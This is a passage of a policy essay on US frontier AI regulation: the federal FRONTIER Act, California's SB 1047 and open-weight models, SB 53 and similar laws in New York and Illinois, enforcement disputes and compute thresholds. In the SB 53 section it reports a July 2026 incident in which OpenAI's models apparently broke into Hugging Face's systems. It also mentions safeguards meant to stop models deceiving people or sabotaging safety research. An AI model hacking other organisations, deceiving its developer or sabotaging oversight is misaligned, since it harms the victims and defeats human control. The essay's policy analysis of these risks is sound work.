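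The capture charge is stronger against the content of the rules. Each safety framework would have to incorporate "widely-accepted" industry approaches, and the leading companies' current practices are the obvious source. A newcomer with a different method might have to copy theirs. To limit the companies' influence, the bill would require auditors to be independent of the industry and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report on that independence every year.

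Amodei's plan also includes two positions that a company seeking protection would be unlikely to take. He wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he says that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports these passages in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The positions don't prove that Amodei is disinterested, but they would leave Anthropic more exposed to state regulation and lawsuits.

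Sacks also answered calls for a slowdown in September by telling Amodei to go ahead and slow down, since "you guys are the frontier", and to stop pretending to need other people's permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). House Speaker Mike Johnson likewise said that the companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe, and warned about competition from China. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses customers to one that doesn't. Amodei described this danger as a "race to the bottom" driven by commercial incentives (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

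The discretion the bills give to one official worries me more than capture. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. The Secretary could also keep a model off the market for weeks based on a preliminary view of the evidence. Platformer reported fears that the Trump administration would use a licensing system to extract favors from companies. Supporters can answer that deadlines, hearings and published orders would be harder to abuse than Lutnick's private letter. That is a good reason to prefer the bill to the current situation, provided officials cannot go back to the older powers when they find the new procedure inconvenient.

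### What the November elections change

In September the main obstacle was the Republican leadership. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the companies' warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess to concentrate on child safety. On 16 September Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately.

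The Democrats then won both houses in November and will take control in January 2027. Thune and Cruz will lose the posts that let them decide what reaches a Senate vote, and Johnson will no longer be Speaker. The FRONTIER Act and the other pending bills will expire with the current Congress, so their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and therefore many Republican votes.

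Democrats also have reason to hesitate, because until January 2029 a law modeled on the FRONTIER Act would give its emergency power to Trump's Commerce Secretary. They may want stronger protections for the companies than the July bill contains, such as letting a judge examine the evidence while a provisional order is in force.

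## California's SB 1047 and the predicted end of open models

The federal bills of 2026 mostly depend on a company being able to shut down its own model, but nobody can shut down an open-weight model once other people have downloaded it. Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about what the law should require of developers who release such models. Opponents predicted that the bill would end the open release of the most capable models, although no clause in it banned them.

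### The bill as Wiener introduced it

The first version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), dated 7 February 2024, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that would probably perform about as well on common benchmarks. It set no minimum cost, so it would also have applied to a small team that found a cheap way to match the leading models.

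Before training began, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination", which meant reasonably ruling out that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The bill defined such a capability as one that made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, including mass deaths from a biological weapon and cyberattacks doing $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The developer also had to allow for abilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data).

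A developer that could not make the determination had to:

- write and follow a safety plan, with tests and the conditions for a shutdown;
- be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model;
- put reasonable safeguards in place before release, so that nobody could use the model, or another model derived from it, to cause critical harm;
- set reasonable requirements for people who built derived models;
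- hold back the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

The bill counted any copy of a model as a derivative, whether unmodified or modified to any degree. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. Nearly all the duties fell on the original developer. A court could fine a developer that broke them up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor, and up to 30% for later violations. It could also order the model's deletion after a disaster or when one was imminent.

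The shutdown clause was badly drafted for open models. It defined a shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives on every computer within the "custody, control, or possession of a person", but did not specify which person. If that person was the developer, the duty applied only to the developer's own machines, but if it was anyone, no developer of an open model could comply.

A March version of the bill added some protection for honest mistakes. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a developer that had wrongly judged its model safe would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model. But a company that had already published the weights could not stop other people from operating their copies.

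### From liability to closed models

The critics' prediction runs as follows:

1. A company publishes a model's weights and can no longer watch, change or withdraw the copies.
2. A stranger removes the safeguards by fine-tuning a copy.
3. The altered copy helps someone cause a disaster.
4. California sues the company that trained the original.
5. Other companies decide that publishing weights is not worth the risk, and keep their next models closed.

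The predicted end of open models would not require a second law, because the last step would be a decision by companies. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* conceded that the bill would not ban any existing open-source model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out of open-source AI near today's frontier". The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, similarly warned in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* that liability for every later use "will make open sourcing models unviable".

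Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain and now runs DeepLearning.AI, supplied the technical premise for this prediction. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) compared an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law held motor makers liable for bombs, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He added that nobody knew how to prevent fine-tuning from removing an open model's safety training. In a later letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, he also worried that a jury might decide, years after a release, that safeguards which had seemed reasonable were not.

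Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI, had told the bill's authors much the same in April. He argued in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could build such tools. He also thought safety would suffer, because outside experts find flaws in open models.

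Other critics concentrated on the shutdown duty. GZERO Media's *California wants to prevent an AI "catastrophe"* reported that the startup incubator Y Combinator called it a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". In an opinion article for *Fortune*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued that programmers would hesitate to build on a program that somebody might delete. "This kill switch will devastate the open-source community," she wrote, and asked how universities would train students without open models to study.

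Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the broadest prediction. He said that without open-source AI there would be no academic research on large models and "AI start-ups will just die". Lovely (2024) quotes him in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* and disputes most of the critics' claims about the bill.

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), often called a16z, made a detailed legal case against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. It argued that the bill favored closed models and that hackers could exploit a built-in kill switch. The firm also distrusted a committee that the bill would have created to advise on open models. The committee's guidelines would be voluntary, but the firm thought they could only add to developers' burdens, because courts often use official guidelines to decide what is reasonable.

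### What the amendments changed

Wiener and the legislature's committees revised the bill repeatedly. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions between 5 June and 22 August alone, so people arguing about the bill were often reading different texts. The table compares the first version with the one the legislature passed at the end of August.

| Objection | February text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
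| A developer cannot shut down strangers' copies | Shutdown of all copies held by "a person" | Shutdown only of training runs, models and copies that the developer controls |
| The bill would catch small developers | More than 10^26 operations or similar performance, with no minimum cost | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million |
| The original developer answers for every altered copy | No limit on the alteration | A fine-tuner takes over at 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million |
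| Nobody can judge a model before training it | Safety determination before training | No determination, but every covered developer writes a safety plan |
| Nobody can rule out misuse | Reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | Take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harm |

Several of these changes came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that a developer had to test a model before training it but could not test it without training it. The committee agreed and removed the exemption that depended on judging a model before training it. Another critic, the AI Alliance, had instead asked lawmakers to make the exemption workable for open-source developers.

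The committee also said that the open-source community could "rest easy" about the kill switch, because the shutdown duty covered only models that developers themselves controlled. Wiener told Lovely that he had never intended the duty to apply to open models and had amended the bill to make that clear.

Andreessen Horowitz replied that the amended wording did not quite match these assurances. The duty covered derivatives only if a developer controlled them, but the text put no such limit on the original model. The gap was real but perhaps harmless, because the same text classed an unmodified copy as a derivative. The final version closed it by adding "controlled by a developer" to the original model too.

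Li's warning about the kill switch was therefore mostly out of date when she published her article on 6 August. The psychologist and AI commentator Gary Marcus told her in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that the duty no longer applied to open models once they had left the developer's control. Her complaint about liability for other people's misuse was still largely accurate.

Some critics did not account for the amendments. Techdirt's *SB 1047*, written when the bill was on Newsom's desk, still attacked the positive safety determination, which was no longer in the text. It also described BERT, a small language model that Google released in 2018, as a covered model, even though its own figure for the much larger GPT-3, about 10^23 operations, was a thousandth of the threshold.

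The committee was more candid about liability than about the kill switch. Under its amendments, the original developer stayed responsible for a model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train the smallest covered model. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety through that much fine-tuning. It cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text that a model processes). GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to a leak that the committee thought roughly right. The committee responded by letting a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, revise the threshold from 2027.

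### The committee's denial of a licensing regime

The same analysis said that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". No official would have had to approve a model. But under the committee's own amendments, from 2028 a developer would have needed a certificate from a private auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The new state division would have accredited the auditors.

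Such a rule comes close to licensing, since the developer must wait for someone's approval, even if that person doesn't work for the state. The denial was therefore weaker in June than it sounded. It fits the final text better, because lawmakers replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that was not required before release. On this point the bill moved away from licensing as it advanced, the opposite of what a slippery-slope argument predicts.

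### One model and three strangers

A hypothetical case shows how much of the liability argument survived. Suppose a company spends $120 million training a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Three strangers each fine-tune a copy, and a criminal uses one of those copies in a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage to a power grid.

| Fine-tuning of the copy | Who had the duty to prevent this: first text | Final text |
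|---|---|---|
| 10^21 operations, $1,000 | The original company | Probably the original company |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, $20 million | The original company | The original company |
| 4 × 10^25 operations, $40 million | The original company | The fine-tuner |

Under the first text, all three copies are derivatives, so the original company must consider them before release. Under the final text, the stranger who spends $40 million has created a new covered model and becomes its developer. The stranger who spends $20 million has passed the $10 million minimum but not the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, which costs $30 million to reach at these prices, so that copy is still a derivative of the company's model. The $10 million minimum would have mattered only after computing costs had fallen by two-thirds.

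The $1,000 case matters most because that is how somebody would strip out safeguards, and the final text handles it badly. Read literally, the text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a $1,000 copy would not count. This looks like a drafting mistake. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* ignores it and treats every fine-tuned copy below the computing limit as a derivative. Even on the literal reading, a court might have held the company responsible because the model it published had "materially enabled" the attack.

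The duty would have made the company liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care. The civil penalty could then have reached 10% of the computing cost, or $12 million, for a first violation and 30%, or $36 million, for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages, which could have exceeded the penalty after a $600 million attack.

Some lesser-known provisions of the final text support the critics. The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability to a user in return for access to the model, so a company could not have used its model's license to protect itself. In judging reasonable care, a court could have compared the company's safety plan with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A developer of open models would have looked worse in that comparison, because developers of closed models can monitor their customers and cut them off.

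Other provisions support the sponsors' case. The bill's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. A developer therefore had little to fear from the bill if its open model, without safeguards, could do little more than a search engine could.

The dispute therefore depends on how dangerous a model is without its safeguards. A developer that knows strangers can remove them for $1,000 can hardly cite them as proof of reasonable care. The final text would probably have allowed the release of open models that were fairly harmless without safeguards and blocked those that could help kill large numbers of people. The bill's sponsors wanted that result, but for opponents it could still mean the end of open frontier models if every leading model eventually became that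 dangerous.

People who agreed that the amendments had helped disagreed about whether they had helped enough. The law professor Mark Lemley, in Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, thought they had reduced the harm to open source but compliance would still be a significant burden. Ng granted in TIME's *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024) that the new dollar limits and the end of criminal perjury for developers had made the bill "less bad", but he still expected compliance costs to discourage open releases. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that the aim of making developers more accountable matched his company's earlier positions, but he objected to how the bill was written.

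### The veto

Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia's *Open Letter*, which had 228 signatories, asked Newsom to veto the bill because it would "stifle open-source AI development". Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. His objections, which included the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models, were not specific to open models. Fortune reported that he called the bill too broad and proposed that a group of researchers led by Li work out new guardrails.

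The prediction that SB 1047 would end open release is therefore untested. So is the opposite prediction from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who supported the bill and told Lovely that the damage critics foresaw would not happen. Meta and OpenAI both released open-weight models in 2025, but the law was not in force, so those releases don't show what either company would have done under it.

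The sponsors changed most of the provisions that critics had attacked, which suggests that some of the objections were sound. Predictions about the February text should therefore be judged separately from those about the August text. A duty to be able to shut down every copy in the world would almost certainly have ended open release of covered models. Whether "reasonable care" would have done so depended on how courts applied it, and no court ever heard a case.

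### What Washington did about open weights

Many opponents of SB 1047 also feared that governments worried about catastrophic AI would eventually restrict open models. This wider prediction is easier to check than the one about the bill itself.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 had told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published its report in July 2024, while California was still amending SB 1047. The agency assessed how much risk open weights add beyond the risk from closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence, compare it with warning signs agreed in advance, and act if the risks grew.

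Critics had attacked the order as a route to government control, but the official advice it produced was to leave open models unrestricted for now. The advice kept restrictions available as an option, and Trump revoked the order before anyone could see how a long-running monitoring program would have used that option.

Later measures also allowed developers to publish model weights. The Biden administration's short-lived export rule of January 2025 exempted published weights. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models. California's SB 53 does not forbid developers to publish weights.

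Governments have been less welcoming to Chinese developers. In early 2025 Texas, New York and other states barred the chatbot app of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, from government devices, citing data security and Chinese government influence. The bans do not stop anyone from downloading DeepSeek's weights on other devices.

The wider prediction is rated "not borne out by December 2026" because no federal law or order appears to have prohibited an American developer from releasing a model's weights by then. The White House's voluntary review of new frontier models also excludes open models for now.

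If the federal government does restrict an open model, it is more likely to use export controls than liability. A company under an order like Lutnick's of June 2026 could not publish a model's weights, because it could not keep foreigners from downloading them. Export rules generally exempt software that is already public, so officials would have to act before the release, and the company could challenge their authority. Such an order would not depend on SB 1047 or any other safety law.

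The pending federal bills could also affect open models. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could stop a release, but it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. If the shutdown duty in the AI Kill Switch Act extends to copies that other people hold, no developer of an open model could comply. Congress would then be repeating a mistake that California corrected in SB 1047 over the summer of 2024.

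## California's SB 53 as a first step to stricter state laws

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, a much milder bill by the same senator. It has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, so there is now some evidence about whether a modest state law leads to stricter ones.

### What SB 53 requires and what it leaves out

Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Under the text that AGORA reproduces, such a company must:

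- publish a safety framework and follow it, covering how it tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft;
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its risk assessments;
- send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from its own internal use of its models, normally every three months;
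- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury;
- refrain from punishing employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns.

Frontier developers with less revenue have fewer and lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and follow the whistleblower rules. Only the state attorney general can seek fines, which are at most $1 million per violation and apply only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would be breaking the law but would not face this fine. For the smallest company that could face it, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue.

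The biggest part of SB 1047 that SB 53 leaves out is liability for harm. Under SB 53, a company that publishes a weak safety plan, follows it and then has a disaster may not have broken the law, although victims could still sue for ordinary negligence. Wiener also gave up SB 1047's yearly audit, its shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

Lawmakers weakened SB 53 further as it moved through the legislature. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, lists the concessions they made to reduce opposition. They removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to events that caused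 harm, a change that became important ten months later. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), Winshell attributed the weakening to tech industry lobbying.

### The "foot in the door" warning

AI companies and their trade groups each described part of the route from SB 53 to the heavier rules that Albergotti reported they feared.

OpenAI's comparison with CEQA, California's environmental review law, comes from a letter to Newsom by its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane. In *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) also worried that startups would face "a liability regime that pushes them out of California". The next day, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork of state rules" emerging from the 1,000 or so bills then before state legislatures. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other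 trade groups told legislators that special whistleblower rules for one industry would set "a poor precedent". After Newsom signed the bill, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said the federal government should lead instead (Lima-Strong, *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*).

Together, these complaints amount to a fairly complete slippery-slope prediction:

1. California creates a legal category, the frontier developer, and defines the catastrophic risks that such a company must manage.
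2. Other states copy the definitions.
3. Later bills give the same companies heavier duties, such as audits and liability for harm.
4. The growing cost drives companies out of California.

Supporters of SB 53 were fairly open about wanting more. One of the law's findings is that models from smaller companies may become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom's signing statement described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A year later, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) called SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be the last. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote that report, had helped lead the expert group whose recommendations SB 53 put into law. According to the report, many governments will also want proof of safety testing "before they allow models to be deployed", a requirement that seems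 very similar to licensing.

Opponents were therefore right about what the law's supporters intended, but they were less consistent about what they wanted themselves. OpenAI asked California to exempt smaller developers, while the three trade groups in effect argued for a broader law by complaining that SB 53 left out small companies with risky models, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

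### New York moved toward California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53 only in July, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which already compared them with RAISE. These dates don't fit the description of RAISE as a replication of SB 53 in The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI*. Defeating SB 53 that September would not have stopped RAISE, which had passed both houses three months earlier.

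The resemblance probably comes from SB 1047, an earlier bill that combined safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection in its rules for developers of the largest models. The Assembly committee lists SB 1047 among the inspirations for SB 53.

SB 53 seems to have made the final version of RAISE milder. The bill that New York's legislature passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that lowered those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law also uses California's $500 million revenue threshold but keeps its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

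Hochul might have demanded lower fines even without SB 53. But by December California had a law that capped fines at $1 million, and companies could reasonably ask New York to match it. If they did, SB 53 helped weaken another state's law, the opposite of what the California bill's opponents predicted.

### Illinois added the audit

Illinois is much better evidence for the slippery slope. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, nine months after Newsom signed SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws, and another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, reached much the same conclusion.

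Illinois also went further by requiring large frontier developers to pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply, a duty that has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is the source for the incident deadlines.

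| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Threshold for the main duties | A model above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | A frontier model and revenue above $500 million | A model above a set amount of computation and revenue above $500 million |
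| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| New liability for harm | None | None | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Each law is a little stricter than the one before it, roughly as opponents expected. The prediction that other states would copy SB 53 and add audits came true through the predicted steps, but the evidence comes from only one state.

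SB 53 probably made a stricter law in Illinois only modestly more likely. If it had failed, Illinois lawmakers could have worked from RAISE, which might then have kept its larger fines. The audit had already been in SB 1047, and in SB 53 itself until the September amendments. SB 53 may have contributed most by letting legislators see that the leading companies were still releasing models under it. It was the only one of these laws in force while Illinois was considering its bill.

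Companies helped other states copy SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it, but then backed the New York and Illinois laws. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections while Congress debates, and those protections eventually become a national standard. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, commented that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me".

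Because OpenAI feared a patchwork of state laws, it came to support spreading one set of rules from state to state. It may also have hoped to prevent stricter laws, which would fit with the lower fines in New York. But it backed the Illinois law even though that law requires audits, so avoiding stricter duties cannot have been its only aim.

### Liability has grown separately

None of the three state laws makes a developer liable for harm because its model caused a disaster. They punish companies for failing to publish, report or keep their promises, and attorneys general bring the cases. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the Illinois law gives private citizens no right to sue. As of December 2026, the prediction that the frontier-developer category would lead to such liability had not come true.

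California has made some lawsuits over AI easier through other laws. In October 2025 Newsom signed AB 316, which stops defendants from escaping blame by arguing that an AI system acted on its own, and SB 243, which lets people sue the operator of a companion chatbot if they are harmed by a violation of the law's rules. Legislators considered both bills at the same time as SB 53, so neither grew out of it, and both apply whether or not a company is a frontier developer.

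In 2026 legislators returned to companion chatbots with SB 1119, a children's safety bill. In *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), OpenAI told Newsom that it "strongly supports" the bill. Newsom's deadline for signing the year's bills passed on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). No bill making frontier developers liable for catastrophic harm appears to have become law in that session.

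### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

The strongest pressure to tighten SB 53 came from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. California officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

That could happen because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it passes the law's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A model could therefore hack another company without its developer having to tell the state.

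Wiener responded that Newsom should have chosen the original bill, SB 1047. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

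A year earlier, OpenAI had warned of a CEQA for AI. Its change of mind may have been partly self-interested. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, suggested that costly safeguards could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, although he also thought they might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made a similar point about smaller companies in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules.

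The request came ten days before the legislative session ended, probably too late for a new bill. In November, Ziosi still listed fuller reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to secure, so the gap seems to have remained.

A more ambitious bill followed in December. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that it would impose "speed limits" on AI development and is backed by Rob Bonta, the attorney general who enforces SB 53. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026), apparently about the same bill, reports that lawmakers want independent auditors inside the leading companies.

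If the bill passes, opponents of SB 53 will have a strong case that the law was a first step to stricter ones. California would have gone from requiring published plans to requiring resident auditors in about two years, and the official in charge of the first law would have helped promote the second. But the bill is too new to judge, and its ideas could have come from somewhere other than SB 53. Amodei's November plan also included resident evaluators and a speed limit, and the summer's break-ins would have given legislators a reason to act even without SB 53.

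Some people who generally prefer light regulation accept the first step without wanting stricter laws to follow. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It said OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in that framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the framework called for special safeguards at that level, to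 stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that it had not found this ability in its tests. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. Calvin read the same documents and found no ambiguity. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought the lapse especially embarrassing because the law lets a company choose and change its own plan, and requires only that the company not violate the plan or lie about it.

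The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty appears to have followed by early December. The dispute still shows how SB 53 can turn a voluntary promise into a legal obligation, much as Chilson predicted for federal guidance in 2024. The law also gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, because precise ones are easier to break.

This record gives little support to OpenAI's comparison of SB 53 to CEQA. CEQA led to decades of litigation largely because private groups can sue under it, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. Employees can sue over retaliation, but a rival or a neighborhood group cannot use the law to delay a model. OpenAI's prediction had not come true by December 2026, although CEQA itself took years to become a serious obstacle. The warning would be much more plausible if an amendment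 let private parties enforce SB 53.

### Whether companies left California

In August 2024, while the legislature was debating SB 1047, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in *Senate Bill 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in the state.

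Wiener called this a "tired argument", Brice (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger*. He pointed out that the bill would apply to any company offering its services to Californians, so moving the headquarters would not help. SB 53 likewise defines a frontier developer without regard to where it is based. A company would therefore gain much less by moving to Texas to avoid this law than by moving there to avoid a California tax.

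Kwon's prediction was about SB 1047, so it is untested. Lehane's 2025 version was about liability for startups, but SB 53 creates no new liability for harm and exempts startups from most of its duties. Only the broader claim, that frontier AI regulation would drive the industry out of California, can be compared with events since January 2026.

So far the industry has stayed in California. OpenAI and Anthropic still have their headquarters in San Francisco, and OpenAI's letters of August 2024, August 2025 and August 2026 all carry addresses in the city. Developers have also kept releasing frontier models to Californians. Californians did lose access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but because of a federal order.

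The broader claim had therefore not come true by December 2026. However, headquarters are a crude measure, since a company can keep its address while hiring elsewhere, and eleven months is a short time to move a large company. The law also places only a small burden on companies, which gives them little reason to leave. A law with resident auditors and speed limits would give them more reason, though moving would still gain them little if the law applied to them wherever they were based.

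## Compute thresholds and oversight bodies that can grow

Illinois legislators had to pass a statute to go further than California. Some critics of frontier AI laws worried more that a law's reach could expand without a new vote. A law's compute threshold, the amount of training computation at which the law applies, can cover more models if an agency lowers it, or if more models exceed it as AI advances. An oversight body can also take on work beyond the danger it was created to address, which is known as mission creep.

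### Who may move a threshold

Biden's Executive Order 14110 let the Commerce Department revise the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, and the law blog Inside Global Tech compared this to the power that SB 1047 would have given a California agency. In the EU, the Commission may amend the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the national governments object. The Commission can also apply the heavier duties for models above the threshold to a model below it, if it judges that model capable enough, so the EU rules can widen without a change to the threshold.

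The set of models that California's SB 1047 would cover changed from draft to draft. The first definition, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, included models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" and models that should perform about as well. Together, the two phrases could have fixed the standard at the performance of a 2024 model, so the bill would have covered models trained with less and less computation as methods improved. The Senate Judiciary Committee explained in April 2024 that "in 2024" was left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to remove it. The similar-performance clause was also gone by the summer. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) attributes its removal to political pressure.

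In June, the Assembly committee proposed that the Frontier Model Division revise the threshold every year. The committee thought the threshold might have to be lowered, because a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause a disaster, or raised, because one trained with 10^26 might be harmless by the time companies were training models a thousand times larger.

From the New World's *Block SB 1047* exaggerated when it said that the Division could change its standards "at will". The Division would have had to follow the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and it could not have changed the rule that a newly trained model was covered only if its training cost more than $100 million.

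However, the $100 million minimum did not apply to companies that fine-tuned somebody else's covered model. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, pointed this out in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, an essay for his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The Division could have lowered the fine-tuning threshold until it reached almost any company that adapted a large model for schools or law firms.

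Lowering the fine-tuning threshold, though, would have shifted duties from a company like Meta to a small company without bringing any more models under the law, because responsibility for a copy passed to the fine-tuner at that threshold. The final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, dealt with much of the problem through its $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. It also gave the Government Operations Agency power over thresholds, subject to the new board's approval.

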